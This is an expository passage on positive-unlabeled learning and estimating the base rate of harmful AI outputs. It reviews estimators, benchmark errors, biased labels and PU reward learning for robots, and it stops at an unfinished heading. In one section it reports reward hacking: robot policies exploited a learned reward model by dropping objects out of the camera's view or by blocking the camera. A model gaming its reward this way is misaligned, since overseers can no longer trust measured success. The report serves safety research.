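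In 2010, Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced irreducibility and an estimator that searches over many sets S, replacing P(S) and P₊(S) with the share of each sample that falls in S. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) reports that this estimator converges to the true π, but that the convergence can be arbitrarily slow and the search is computationally infeasible. Scott later proved a faster rate under the stronger assumption that there is an *anchor set*, a region that contains a fixed share of the positives and no negatives, like the overt outputs in the example. The error then shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample.

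### Averaging a classifier's scores

Elkan and Noto proposed a much simpler method in 2008. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the labelled positives from the pool, then average its scores on held-out positives. If positives and negatives never look alike, every positive has the same ideal score, n₊/(n₊ + πn), where n₊ is the number of labelled positives and n the size of the pool. An average score of e therefore gives

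π̂ = (n₊/n) · (1−e)/e.

In the example, an overt output again scores 1/6, or 0.167, and an ambiguous one scores 8/208, or 0.038. The average over positives is 0.6 × 0.167 + 0.4 × 0.038 = 0.115, and the estimate is 0.153, about 50% higher than the true value. The estimate is too high because the safe outputs among the ambiguous ones lower the average score.

Using the highest score, 0.167, instead of the average would fix this and give an estimate of exactly 0.1. Several papers do this, but one overconfident score can then determine the estimate, and Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that the method is less robust to errors in the scores.

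### Matching the positives to the pool

Another approach scales the positive distribution p₊ by a factor θ and estimates π as the θ that makes θp₊ match p most closely. *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2016) shows why the obvious version overestimates π.

The usual measures of fit compare the ratio θp₊/p with 1. When θ = π, this ratio is the true chance that an output is positive, so it is correctly below 1 wherever the classes overlap, because some outputs there are negative. But any shortfall from 1 worsens the measured fit, and raising θ reduces the shortfall. With the Pearson distance, which averages half the squared difference from 1 over the pool, the best θ in the example is 0.147. Elkan and Noto's method is a form of the same matching, which explains why its error is so similar.

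The L₁ distance, which uses the absolute difference, does better here. Raising θ above 0.1 worsens the fit on overt outputs, which contain 60% of the positives, and improves it on ambiguous ones, which contain 40%, so the best θ is 0.1. This estimate depends on how the positives are split. If only 40 of the 100 harmful outputs were overt and the other 60 were among the 200 ambiguous outputs, the improvement on ambiguous outputs would outweigh the worse fit on overt ones, and the estimate would be 0.33.

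Du Plessis and colleagues remove this dependence by making the penalty infinite wherever θp₊ exceeds p. For every remaining θ, the L₁ distance is 1−θ, so the best fit is the largest permitted θ, which is π_max.

To apply this to samples, they place a smooth bump (a Gaussian kernel) at every data point. For each bump ℓ, let

β_ℓ = θ × (average height of the bump over the labelled positives) − (average height over the pool).

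A positive β_ℓ means that θp₊ is larger than p near that point. The estimated distance is

(1/λ) · Σ max(0, β_ℓ)² − θ + 1,

and the estimate of π is the θ that minimises it. The sum punishes a θ that is too large, while the term −θ pushes it up. Cross-validation sets the width of the bumps and the constant λ. If we use the three groups of the example in place of the bumps, the minimum is at 0.1 + λ/0.72, which is 0.114 for λ = 0.01. A small λ therefore matters most when harm is rare.

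The formula needs no iterative optimisation, which makes the method fast. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* still recommended it in 2025.

### Testing what is left after removing the positives

Ramaswamy and colleagues think it too roundabout to estimate a classifier's score for every possible output when the goal is a single number. Their method looks at what would remain of the pool after removing a share θ of positives:

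(p − θp₊) / (1−θ).

This is a valid distribution for θ up to π_max, but larger values make some probabilities negative. At θ = 0.2, for instance, overt outputs would have a probability of (0.06 − 0.12)/0.8 = −0.075.

The algorithm detects this point with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two outputs are. It represents each distribution by its average similarity to other points, then measures the distance from the remainder to the nearest valid probability weighting of the sample points. With exact distributions, this distance is zero up to π_max and rises from there. With samples, the start of the rise is blurred, so the algorithm uses binary search to find where the slope of the distance passes a threshold. The two versions, KM1 and KM2, differ only in this threshold. KM1 uses 1/√n, where n is again the smaller sample size, and KM2 uses 80% of the initial slope plus 20% of the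 final slope.

The error in the estimated base rate shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the sample size, if the data meet a condition that generalises anchor sets and the threshold lies in the right range. That range depends on quantities the team doesn't know, so KM1 and KM2 set the threshold by rules of thumb.

The search runs over 1/(1−θ), from 1 to 10, and stops when the remaining interval is narrower than 0.04. With these settings the method can only return estimates between about 3.4% and 90%. If harm is rare, a team would need a much finer search, and a team in the safe-labelled setting might need a higher upper limit. The method also compares every pair of data points, so 100,000 outputs require 10 billion similarities. It solves two optimisation problems at each step of the search.

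### Best-bin estimation

Garg and colleagues return to the ratio P(S)/P₊(S), but they use a classifier to choose the sets. They consider only sets of the form "all outputs that score at least c", which reduces the search to a single cutoff. Write r(c) for the share of positives that score at least c, and q(c) for the share of the pool that does. *Best-bin estimation* then works as follows:

1. Hold out some of the labelled positives and some of the pool, and train a classifier on the rest to tell positives from the pool.
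2. Score the held-out data, and calculate r(c) and q(c) for every cutoff c.
3. Choose the cutoff that minimises q(c)/r(c) + (1+γ)/r(c) · [√(ln(4/δ)/2n) + √(ln(4/δ)/2n₊)].
4. Return q(c)/r(c) at that cutoff as the estimate.

n and n₊ are the numbers of held-out pool outputs and positives, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and γ is a small constant (0.01 in the experiments). The review check used the same ratio, q/r, but multiplied it by the precision to get π. Best-bin estimation assumes that the precision above the best cutoff is 100%.

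The long term in step 3 is a confidence bound. At a very high cutoff only a few outputs remain, so the ratio is mostly noise, and picking the lowest of many noisy ratios would give an estimate that is too low. The bound grows as r(c) shrinks, which makes cutoffs that leave very few outputs less likely to be chosen.

It can also lead to a bin that is too large. Suppose the team holds out all 1,000 pool outputs and all 20 labelled positives, uses a classifier trained on other data, and sets δ = 0.1. The overt outputs have a ratio of 0.1, which rises to a total of 0.68 when the bound is added. The overt and ambiguous outputs together have a ratio of 0.26 but a total of 0.61, because they contain all the positives. The method therefore picks the larger bin and returns 0.26. It would need about 50 held-out positives to pick the overt outputs and return 0.1.

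Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks like 1/√n if some cutoff has a fixed share of positives above it and no negatives. If some negatives also score above the cutoff, the estimate is too high by up to (1−π) times the share of negatives above the cutoff divided by the share of positives above it. The classifier doesn't have to be optimal. In one of their constructed cases, a linear classifier trained on positives and the unlabeled pool is tilted away from the best boundary, but its highest scores still belong only to positives.

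The guarantee limits the absolute error, but a useful estimate of a rare harm's base rate needs a small relative error. Even with a million outputs in the held-out pool, √(ln(4/δ)/n) is about 0.0019 for δ = 0.1, more than ten times the 0.017% rate of threatening content in OpenAI's prompts. Actual errors may be well below the guaranteed limit.

### Alternating between estimating and training

A large network trained to separate positives from the pool eventually memorises the hidden positives as negatives. The top bin then becomes less pure, and the estimate gets worse. Garg and colleagues therefore combine best-bin estimation with a training method that discards probable positives. After a warm-up of ordinary training, each pass through the data has three steps:

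1. Estimate π̂ from the held-out data with best-bin estimation.
2. Set aside the share π̂ of the pool that the classifier scores as most positive.
3. Train on the labelled positives against the rest of the pool, treating the rest as negative.

In the example, training with a correct estimate of 0.1 sets aside the 60 overt outputs and 40 of the ambiguous ones, so the overt outputs no longer appear with both labels. The other 160 ambiguous outputs remain as negatives, although on average 32 of them are harmful. The proof that this kind of training can produce a perfect classifier applies only when the classes don't overlap.

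The warm-up matters because early estimates are often close to 1, and using them would set aside the entire pool. Training worked without the warm-up on many tasks, but one network trained without it to separate cats from dogs learned nothing.

This procedure both estimates π and trains the classifier, so it can replace the PU risk. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with five classes as positives and five as negatives, it reached 82.7% accuracy without knowing π, compared with 77.2% for the non-negative correction using the true value.

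### Accuracy on benchmarks

Garg and colleagues compared their two estimators with several older ones on pools where half the examples were positive. Among the older ones, AlphaMax computes a likelihood for each possible base rate and looks for the point where the likelihood drops. DEDPUL estimates the densities of a classifier's scores, then alternately updates the base rate and each example's chance of being positive, without retraining the classifier. The table gives the average absolute error of the base rate estimates on these pools.

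| Dataset and network | Elkan–Noto | AlphaMax | KM2 | DEDPUL | Best bin | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five (ResNet) | 0.192 | 0.125 | 0.168 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.026 |
| CIFAR-10, dogs and cats (ResNet) | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.331 | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.078 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 and 5–9 (fully connected) | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
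| Handwritten digits, 1 and 7 (fully connected) | 0.028 | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| IMDb film reviews (BERT) | 0.120 | 0.070 | – | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

The alternating method has the lowest error in every row, even though Garg and colleagues gave the other classifier-based methods an advantage. They stopped training those methods at the best point, which they found using true labels that a PU team would not have. But the ranking depends on the choice of network. With a fully connected network on the first task, the alternating method had an error of 0.225, worse than DEDPUL's 0.138.

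KM2 looks much better on small tabular datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on six datasets, averaging its error over six mixtures with different true priors for each dataset. With 3,200 samples, its error ranged from 0.012 on simulated waveforms to 0.067 on mushrooms. On a spam dataset, its error was 0.028, compared with 0.063 for AlphaMax and 0.129 for Elkan and Noto's method. With only 400 samples, KM2's errors ranged from 0.032 to 0.160.

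The difference probably comes from the kind of data. KM2 needs a useful measure of similarity, and for images Garg and colleagues gave it a 50-dimensional linear summary of the pixels. The classifier-based methods need only a score, so they work with any network, including language models such as BERT. KM2 could be run on a network's internal features instead, but neither comparison tests this or includes penalised L₁ matching.

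These results provide little evidence about estimating the base rate when harm is rare. Garg and colleagues also varied the true prior, and the alternating method still performed best, but on CIFAR-10 and IMDb they left out high priors because every method gave trivial results. This is a concern when the labelled examples are safe, because the prior is then the share of safe examples, which is high when harm is rare. Ramaswamy and colleagues included some rare positives, with true priors between about 3% and 8% in half of their mixtures from a page-layout dataset. KM1's average error on that dataset was 0.020 with 3,200 samples, but the average also includes mixtures with priors of 69% to 87%. An error of 0.020 would be small relative to those priors, but it would be most of the base rate in the mixture with the rarest positives.

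### Replacing irreducibility with independence

All of these methods need some outputs that are almost certainly positive. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, instead assume that there are two features that are independent of each other within one class.

Suppose a new pool has π = 0.1, and we record whether each output mentions a weapon and whether it gives step-by-step instructions. Among safe outputs, 10% have the first feature and 20% have the second, and the two are independent, so 2% have both. Among harmful outputs, 80% have each feature and 70% have both. Across the whole pool, 17% have the first feature, 26% have the second and 8.8% have both. The features are correlated in the whole pool because harmful outputs tend to have both.

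Now remove a share θ of positives from the pool, as in the kernel method. If θ is right, only safe outputs remain and the correlation disappears. Setting it to zero gives

0.0438 − 0.444θ + 0.06θ² = 0,

with the solutions 0.1 and 7.3. Only the first can be a base rate. Irreducibility fails in this pool, since safe outputs occur with every combination of features, and π_max is 0.088/0.7 = 0.126. An estimator that relies on irreducibility would be a quarter too high even with unlimited data.

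Hirose and colleagues tested their method on four datasets after moving 20% of the positives into the negative class, which breaks irreducibility. True priors were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, with 2,000 samples from each source. The method's errors ranged from 0.013 to 0.053, compared with 0.027 to 0.152 for KM2 and 0.043 to 0.117 for DEDPUL. But they had also resampled the features to make them independent, which guaranteed that the method's assumption held. On unmodified medical and agricultural data with a prior of 0.5, average errors were between 0.018 and 0.050, but they used labelled data to find suitable pairs of features, which a PU team couldn't do.

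Such a team could at least test the assumption using a method from Hirose and colleagues, which needs two pools with different base rates but doesn't need to know those rates. When the features had a correlation of 0.2 within the positive class, the test detected it in 57% of trials with 500 samples per pool and in 99% with 2,000. It raised a false alarm in about 4% of trials. However, Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) explain in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* that one generally can't verify irreducibility from unlabeled mixtures alone, because it concerns a component nobody observes.

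For chatbot replies, it may be hard to find two informative features that are independent among safe replies, since topic, length and tone tend to be correlated. The team can instead have reviewers label a few of the outputs that have both features. If the reviewers find that 79.5% of these are harmful, multiplying 0.126 by 0.795 gives the true base rate of 0.1.

### What a learner can do without the base rate

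Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, ask how well one can classify when π is unknown. If some available classifier makes no mistakes, π isn't needed. The learner takes the classifiers that flag every labelled positive and chooses the one that flags the least of the unlabelled pool. Getting the error below ε requires both samples to grow roughly in proportion to d/ε, where d measures how flexible the set of classifiers is.

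In the running example no classifier is perfect, and this rule would flag all 260 overt and ambiguous outputs.

When every classifier makes some mistakes, ignorance of π has a cost that more data can't remove. Imagine a pool in which all outputs look identical. The labelled positives and the pool then look the same whether 10% or 90% of the outputs are harmful. Any fixed decision is wrong 90% of the time in one of these cases, while the best decision would be wrong 10% of the time. Mansouri and Ben-David use this construction to prove that, without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee an error below

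max(π, 1−π) / min(π, 1−π)

times the best possible. They also show that a learner can get arbitrarily close to this limit by minimising the share of the pool flagged plus the share of positives missed. This amounts to assuming π̂ = 0.5. In the example it again flags the overt and ambiguous outputs, for an error rate of 16%. The best rule has an error rate of 4%, so the guarantee allows up to 36%, although flagging nothing would be wrong only 10% of the time.

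A rough estimate of π improves the guarantee considerably. With enough data, the error is at most the best possible error multiplied by the larger of

(2π̂−π)/π and π/(2π̂−π).

An estimate that is 20% too high gives a factor of 1.4, one that is 20% too low gives 1.67, and one that is twice the true value gives 3. The factor grows without limit as π̂ falls towards π/2, the point where the classifier stops flagging anything.

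The requirement of "enough data" is hard to meet when harm is rare. The guarantee requires both samples to grow like d/ε², where ε is the extra error that the team will accept. The result is only meaningful if ε is smaller than the base rate, so at a base rate of 0.017%, 1/ε² must exceed about 35 million.

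## When do the estimators give the wrong answer?

Comparing labelled positives with the unlabelled pool can at best estimate π_max, the largest base rate that fits both samples. This equals the true base rate π only if some kind of output is always harmful and the labelled positives resemble the hidden ones. If every kind of harmful output has safe look-alikes, the estimate is too high. If the labelled harm is more blatant than the rest, the estimate is usually too low. Small samples and overfitted scores cause further errors, even in a pool that never changes.

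### Harmful outputs with safe look-alikes

Suppose 20 of the plainly safe outputs in the example had the same features as the overt ones. The overt group would then have 80 outputs, 60 of them harmful. It would still contain 60% of the harmful outputs, so it would limit the base rate to 0.08/0.6 = 0.133. The ambiguous group's limit would still be 0.5, so the estimate would be 0.133 instead of 0.1, however much data the team collects.

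Write h(x) for the true chance of harm, πp₊(x)/p(x). Since π_max is one divided by the largest value of p₊/p,

π_max = π / (largest value of h).

The largest value here is 60/80, or 75%. The estimator in effect assumes that the most suspicious group is entirely harmful. The classifier's decisions happen to stay the same, because it still flags only the overt group. But its estimated precision is 0.133 × 0.6/0.08 = 100%, while its true precision is 75%.

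Dual-use requests could cause much larger errors. A worried parent and someone planning an attack may use exactly the same words to ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. If even the most suspicious wording comes from a malicious user only one time in ten, the estimate is ten times the true rate. The classifier then flags every request with more than a 5% chance of being malicious, although it should flag none if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. More context, such as the rest of the conversation, might separate some of these cases.

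Outputs that are always safe are probably easier to find than those that are always harmful, so this error is less likely in the safe-labelled setting. In the pool with 20 look-alikes, the safe-labelled estimate is still 0.9.

Some estimators overestimate the base rate even when some harmful examples have no harmless look-alikes. Du Plessis and colleagues drew positives and negatives from two intervals of equal width, with a true prior of 0.7. Pearson matching overestimated the prior whether the intervals overlapped by a quarter or by three quarters. Ordinary L₁ matching overestimated it only with the larger overlap. With exact distributions, Pearson matching would return 0.76 for the smaller overlap and 0.90 for the larger, and L₁ matching would return 1 for the larger.

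Their penalised L₁ method removes this bias but can still be inaccurate. Bekker and Davis compared nine estimators on 11 datasets in which 10% to 76% of examples were positive and the labels satisfied SCAR. Penalised L₁ had the largest average error, 0.37, compared with 0.10 for KM2 and 0.08 for Bekker and Davis's own method, which had the smallest.

### Labels that favour some kinds of harm

Teams learn about harm from user reports, earlier filters and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful outputs). Each source catches some kinds of harm more easily than others. If all 20 labelled positives in the original example were overt, the overt group would contain 100% of the labelled positives and 6% of the pool, so the estimate would be 0.06, which leaves out the 40 ambiguous harmful outputs.

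The usual evaluation would not reveal the problem. A classifier that flags only the 60 overt outputs catches every labelled positive, so its measured recall is 100% although its true recall is 60%.

The error can also go the other way. A red team that looks for subtle failures might supply 4 overt positives and 16 ambiguous ones. The two groups then give limits of 0.06/0.2 = 0.3 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the estimate is 0.25. To cover all these cases, let w(x) be the share of x among labelled positives divided by its share among all positives. Then

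estimate = π / (largest value of h × w).

Safe look-alikes lower h and raise the estimate, while overrepresented harm raises w and lowers the estimate, so the two errors can partly cancel. With 20 safe look-alikes in the overt group and only overt labels, the estimate is 0.08, which is closer to the truth than it would be with either error alone.

Bekker and Davis write that a failure of SCAR always makes the estimated labelling rate too high, which makes the estimated prior too low. This is true if every kind of harm, whether reviewers label it often or rarely, includes some outputs that are certainly harmful. The subtle red-team labels do not meet that condition, because no ambiguous output is certain to be harmful.

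### Modelling how the labels arose

Bekker and Davis's selected-at-random model uses a *propensity score*, the chance that a positive with given features receives a label. Suppose reviewers label outputs from the pool itself and find 30 of the 60 overt harmful outputs and 4 of the 40 ambiguous ones. The propensity scores are then 0.5 and 0.1. If the team knew these scores, it could count each labelled overt output as 2 and each labelled ambiguous output as 10, for a correct total of 60 + 40 = 100.

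If the estimator doesn't know what fraction of harmful outputs reviewers find, the data are consistent with many base rates. Four labels among 200 ambiguous outputs could mean that 40 are harmful and reviewers found a tenth of them, or that only 4 are harmful and reviewers found them all. In *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) prove that irreducibility is not enough to determine the answer, and give two stronger assumptions that are. The table shows the results under each of these assumptions for the same 34 labels, with SCAR for comparison.

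| Assumption | Chance that an ambiguous output is harmful | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every harmful output is equally likely to get a label (SCAR) | 4% | 0.068 |
| The features determine the class with certainty | 100% | 0.26 |
| A positive's chance of a label is proportional to h | 20% | 0.10 |

In the last row, an output's overall chance of a label is h × kh = kh², where k is a constant. All of the overt outputs are harmful and half have labels, so k = 0.5. Of the ambiguous outputs, 2% have labels, so h = √(0.02/0.5) = 0.2. This row is right because the example's labels follow that pattern, but the team couldn't tell this from the data.

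A wrong assumption can lead to large errors. Gerych and colleagues tested both methods on census data with added class overlap and labels that followed the pattern in the last row. A classifier that assumed classes are certain was wrong 75% of the time, compared with 25% for one that used the matching assumption. On a set of photographs with the same labelling pattern, the matching method's propensity scores were off by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.74 for a constant score. With arbitrary labelling probabilities, that method was off by 0.31, about the same as the constant score's 0.30. The method that assumes classes are certain was off by 0.13.

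Bekker and Davis instead assume that the team knows which features influenced the labelling. Their algorithm alternates between training a classifier and training a model of the propensity score. They tested it on 12 tasks with newsgroup posts, where the chance of a label depended on three words. A version that assumed SCAR had an average F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.69 for the full method and 0.74 for a classifier trained with all the labels. Giving the SCAR version the correct overall labelling rate raised its score to 0.65. Correcting the base rate therefore closed about half of the gap with the full method, and the rest of the gap came from training on unrepresentative positives.

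More labels help only if they include every kind of harm. Mansouri and Ben-David show that, even when a perfect classifier exists, the number of labelled positives needed grows in proportion to 1/r, where r is the lowest value of w. The team needs roughly ten times as many labels if ambiguous harm appears among them at a tenth of its true share, and no number is enough if it never appears.

### Estimating each kind of harm separately

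*Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (Kumar and Lambert, 2023) presents a method that doesn't require the team to know what influenced the labelling. In the paper's example, two kinds of positives make up 30% and 70% of the labelled positives but 80% and 20% of the positives in the pool. If no negatives resemble either kind, an estimator that assumes SCAR returns only 0.2/0.7 = 29% of the true base rate. PULSNAR divides the labelled positives into clusters, estimates each cluster's share of the pool separately and adds up the shares.

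In tests on six datasets with biased labels, PULSNAR's estimates stayed close to the truth. Five methods that assume SCAR, including KM2 and DEDPUL, usually underestimated the share of positives when it was 15% or more.

PULSNAR needs each cluster to satisfy irreducibility by itself. In the running example, the overt cluster gives 0.06, but the ambiguous cluster gives 0.2 because it has no features that distinguish it from safe outputs, which brings the total to 0.26. In a later version of *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, Kumar and Lambert also warn that the method may count the same hidden positives twice if the labels do satisfy SCAR, because their rule for choosing the number of clusters always returns at least two. The method still doesn't count harm that has no labelled counterpart.

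*Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* (Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues, 2026) checked PULSNAR against human review. Of 1.33 million US veterans, 1.85% had a diagnostic code for self-harm. Among those without a code, the estimated share with self-harm was 1.65% using an estimator that assumes SCAR and 8.77% using PULSNAR. Reviewers then read 97 uncoded charts, one for each percentage point of predicted probability from 1% to 97%. They found self-harm in 39, compared with the model's prediction of about 48. Shifting all the predictions to match the reviewers' count gave a share of 6.18%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1% to 8.74%. By this measure, the SCAR estimate was about a quarter of the true share and PULSNAR's was 42% too high.

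The corrected figure is uncertain. With an average prediction of 8.77%, at least 65% of the uncoded veterans must have had predictions below 25%, but only 24 of the 97 charts came from that range. The correction therefore assumes that the same shift is right for low and high predictions. The four reviewers also made mistakes. Each read all 39 positive charts, and together they missed the evidence in 17 of the 156 readings.

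### Why rare harm is hard to count

Suppose the team knows that every overt output is harmful and that 60% of harm is overt. It then only has to count overt outputs in the pool and among its 20 labelled positives. The table shows the approximate standard error of P(S)/P₊(S), relative to the true base rate, for a pool of 1,000.

| True base rate | Overt outputs expected in 1,000 | Relative standard error | Pool size for 100 overt outputs |
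|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 22% | 1,700 |
| 1% | 6 | 45% | 17,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 130% | 170,000 |
| 0.017% | 0.1 | 310% | 980,000 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, more than half of such pools contain no overt output, so their estimate is zero. A larger pool reduces this noise, but the 20 labels alone contribute a standard error of 18%.

A few safe look-alikes distort the estimate even more. If one safe output in a thousand falls into the overt group, the estimate rises by about 0.001/0.6 = 0.0017. This is negligible when the true base rate is 10%, but the estimate is 17% too high when the base rate is 1%, nearly three times the true value at 0.1%, and about 11 times at 0.017%. More data would not reduce this error, because it comes from the overlap between safe outputs and the overt group.

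Kumar and Lambert note that few PU methods have been tested on pools with at most 5% positives. In their own tests with a true share of 1%, DEDPUL estimated 2% or more on every dataset. Their own estimator for SCAR data came closer, but its relative overestimates also grew as positives became rarer. They suspect that the choice of smoothing curve matters. DEDPUL uses Gaussian curves, which extend beyond the possible range of scores, while their estimator uses beta curves, which stay within it. A 1% share is still almost 60 times the rate of threatening content in OpenAI's prompts.

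Methods that need a starting guess can also return that guess unchanged. In *Alternate Estimation of a Classifier and the Class-Prior*, Kato, Xu and colleagues (2018) train a classifier with an assumed prior, use its average score on the pool as the next prior, and repeat. In the example, a starting prior of 0.9 leads to 0.26, 0.164, 0.126 and eventually 0.1. But a starting prior of 0.04 stays at 0.04, because below π_max the average score equals the assumed prior.

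The first guess therefore has to be higher than the true prior. But with real samples, a guess far above it can push every score towards 1, as Kato and colleagues saw when they started at 0.9 with a true prior of 0.2. They work around this by lowering the starting value and trying again. Their tests on real data used priors between 0.2 and 0.8, so they don't show whether this works when harm is rare.

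### Scores from a network that has memorised its data

If the network that separates labelled positives from the pool completely memorises its training data, it scores every labelled positive in that data above the cutoff and every pool output below it, so the estimated base rate is zero. Partial memorisation also lowers the estimate. For example, if the labelled positives score 0.5 on average instead of the correct 0.115, Elkan and Noto's method estimates a base rate of (20/1,000) × 0.5/0.5 = 0.02.

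The team therefore needs to hold out both positives and pool outputs. Suppose a network puts 80% of held-out overt outputs above the cutoff, but only 40% of the overt outputs in its training pool. With held-out positives and the training pool, the estimate is (0.4 × 0.06)/(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.05. If the pool outputs are also held out, the estimate is (0.8 × 0.06)/(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.1. The network still misses a fifth of the overt outputs in each sample, so the errors cancel in the ratio.

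Holding out data doesn't make the network better at telling harmful outputs from safe ones. If overfitting makes it give some new safe outputs high scores, the estimate will be too high, as it is with look-alikes.

With only 20 labels, a permanent held-out set would take up labels needed for training. PULSNAR uses five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models, each on four fifths of the data, and scores every example with the model that did not train on it. For chatbot outputs, near-copies should stay in the same fold, or the model may have memorised a near-copy of an output it scores.

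Few experiments isolate this error, but du Plessis and colleagues report a related result. For one of the handwritten digits, two estimators that overestimate the prior led to fewer classification errors than the true prior did. One of their explanations is that the prior and the classifier were estimated from the same data. Another is that the classifier underestimated p₊/p and the high prior compensated. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the estimated prior is right.

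### Checks for a fixed pool

| Check | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Read the highest-scoring outputs in the pool | Safe look-alikes | Harm unlike any labelled example |
| Make a separate estimate from each source of labels | Labels that favour some kinds of harm | A bias that all sources share |
| Add known positives to the held-out pool and estimate again | Noise and poor resolution at low base rates | Safe look-alikes and biased labels |
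| Compare scores on training positives and held-out positives | Memorised labels | Errors that affect both sets equally |
| Read a random sample of low-scoring outputs | Harm that the labels miss | Very rare harm, unless the sample is huge |

If the labels are representative, multiplying the estimate by the share of harm that reviewers find among the highest-scoring outputs still corrects it. In the pool with 20 look-alikes, the corrected estimate is 0.133 × 0.75 = 0.1.

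If every source satisfies SCAR, the estimates from each source should agree, apart from sampling noise. The overt user reports would give 0.06 and the subtle red-team labels 0.25, so at least one set is unrepresentative.

Adding known positives can fail to reveal that an estimate is too high. If the team adds 10 positives with the usual 60/40 split to the pool with look-alikes, the estimated number of harmful outputs rises from 133 to 143, while the true number rises from 100 to 110. The increase is exactly right, but the estimate is still 33 outputs too high.

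Only the last check tests for harm that resembles none of the labels. When the classifier flags just the 60 overt outputs, 40 of the other 940 are harmful, so reading 70 of those 940 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful output. If the rate among low-scoring outputs were 0.017%, the team would have to read about 17,600 for the same chance. The team can save some reading by sampling more heavily where it expects to find harm, as long as it weights each output by the inverse of its chance of selection.

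## What happens when the unlabeled data come from the policy being trained?

If the policy being trained supplies the unlabeled data, the simplest case is pure label shift. The true base rate π_t changes with the training step t, but the distributions of harmful and safe outputs each stay the same.

If training cuts the base rate in the example from 0.1 to 0.01, the next 1,000 outputs contain 6 overt ones, all harmful, and 180 ambiguous ones, of which 4 are harmful. The other 814 are plainly safe. The harmful outputs are still split 60/40 between overt and ambiguous, so the labelled positives represent them as well as before, and only the assumed prior π̂ is wrong.

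### Positive-unlabeled reward learning

Xu and Denil developed their method for simulated robots that learn from examples of success. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the expert. GAIL treats everything the policy does as negative. Once the policy often succeeds, the discriminator can tell its behaviour from the expert's only by irrelevant details, such as artefacts in the camera images, so the reward no longer depends on success.

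Xu and Denil instead treat the policy's behaviour as an unlabeled mixture of success and failure. The expert's states are the labelled positives, the replay buffer is the pool, and π_t is the share of the buffer that counts as success. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of expert states and a small batch of states from the buffer.
2. Update the discriminator with the non-negative PU risk.
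3. Give the policy a reward of −log(1−D(s)), where D(s) is the discriminator's score for state s.
4. Update the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn from stored experience.

They use almost the same procedure to repair reward models. A reward model trained on states with known rewards can badly overestimate the reward in unfamiliar states, and the policy will learn to visit those states. The states with known rewards serve as the labelled positives, and the discriminator is trained to identify other states where the reward model is reliable. The policy receives the predicted reward only where the discriminator's output, D(s), is above 0.5.

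The tasks were walking with a two-legged figure, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm and stacking one cube on another. The discriminator saw only images. For imitation, the baselines were plain GAIL, GAIL with heavily altered training images to discourage memorising, and the PU risk without the floor. Every method came close to expert performance at walking. At lifting, plain GAIL overfitted from the start, while the method with the floor approached expert performance and learned faster than GAIL with altered images. At stacking, the method with the floor fell short of the best possible performance but still beat GAIL by a wide margin.

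The reward-model experiments had similar results. Policies trained on a reward model alone learned to exploit it. In the lifting task, the arm could drop the object and still get a high predicted reward if its gripper was out of the camera's view. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of the objects. Treating the buffer as negative helped at first, but performance on stacking then declined. The PU version with the floor reached the best possible performance.

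### The prior in those experiments

Xu and Denil note that π_t should rise as the policy improves, but they fix π̂ for each run and leave a schedule or a running estimate to future work. They chose the values of π̂ by search. For imitation, they used 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking.

Xu and Denil also compared several values of π̂ in the lifting task. At the end of training, they tested each discriminator on held-out expert demonstrations and failures. With a low π̂ the discriminator classified everything as a failure, and with a high π̂ it classified everything as a success. At 0.5 it classified both sets correctly, and the policy performed best. The same value was best for the reward-model version. They add that the best choice depends on the task and on the number of demonstrations. The comparison doesn't show which value would have been best earlier in training.

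They also tracked the discriminator during training with π̂ = 0.5. The share of the policy's behaviour that it classified as successful rose as the policy improved and ended near 0.5, which they describe as correctly approximating the prior. But the floor can produce this agreement by itself, because it stops the classifier when the flagged share of the pool equals π̂ times recall. Recall here was 100%, so a final share of 0.5 is consistent with any true share up to 0.5.

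In the version published in 2020, Xu and Denil report that imitation performance on the two arm tasks levelled off and eventually declined. They suspect that the method has too many interacting parts, all learning from changing data, for the floor to eliminate overfitting. The fixed prior may contribute. Suppose some irrelevant detail separates all the expert's images from all the policy's. A discriminator that relies on this detail flags every demonstration and nothing in the buffer, so its corrected risk is zero if the loss counts mistakes. A discriminator that recognises success perfectly also flags a share π_t of the buffer, and its corrected risk is

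max{0, π_t − π̂}.

Relying on the detail brings no advantage as long as π_t is below π̂. With π̂ = 0.5 and π_t = 0.9, relying on it lowers the loss by 0.4. In GAIL, it lowers the loss by π_t, so the advantage exists as soon as the policy has any success.

Xu and Denil created such a detail on purpose by giving the surrounding objects a slightly different shape in the demonstrations. The PU versions still outperformed the versions that treat the buffer as negative. This result supports using the PU risk, but it doesn't separate the effect of the fixed prior from the other possible causes of the late decline.

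### Why 0.5 is a special value

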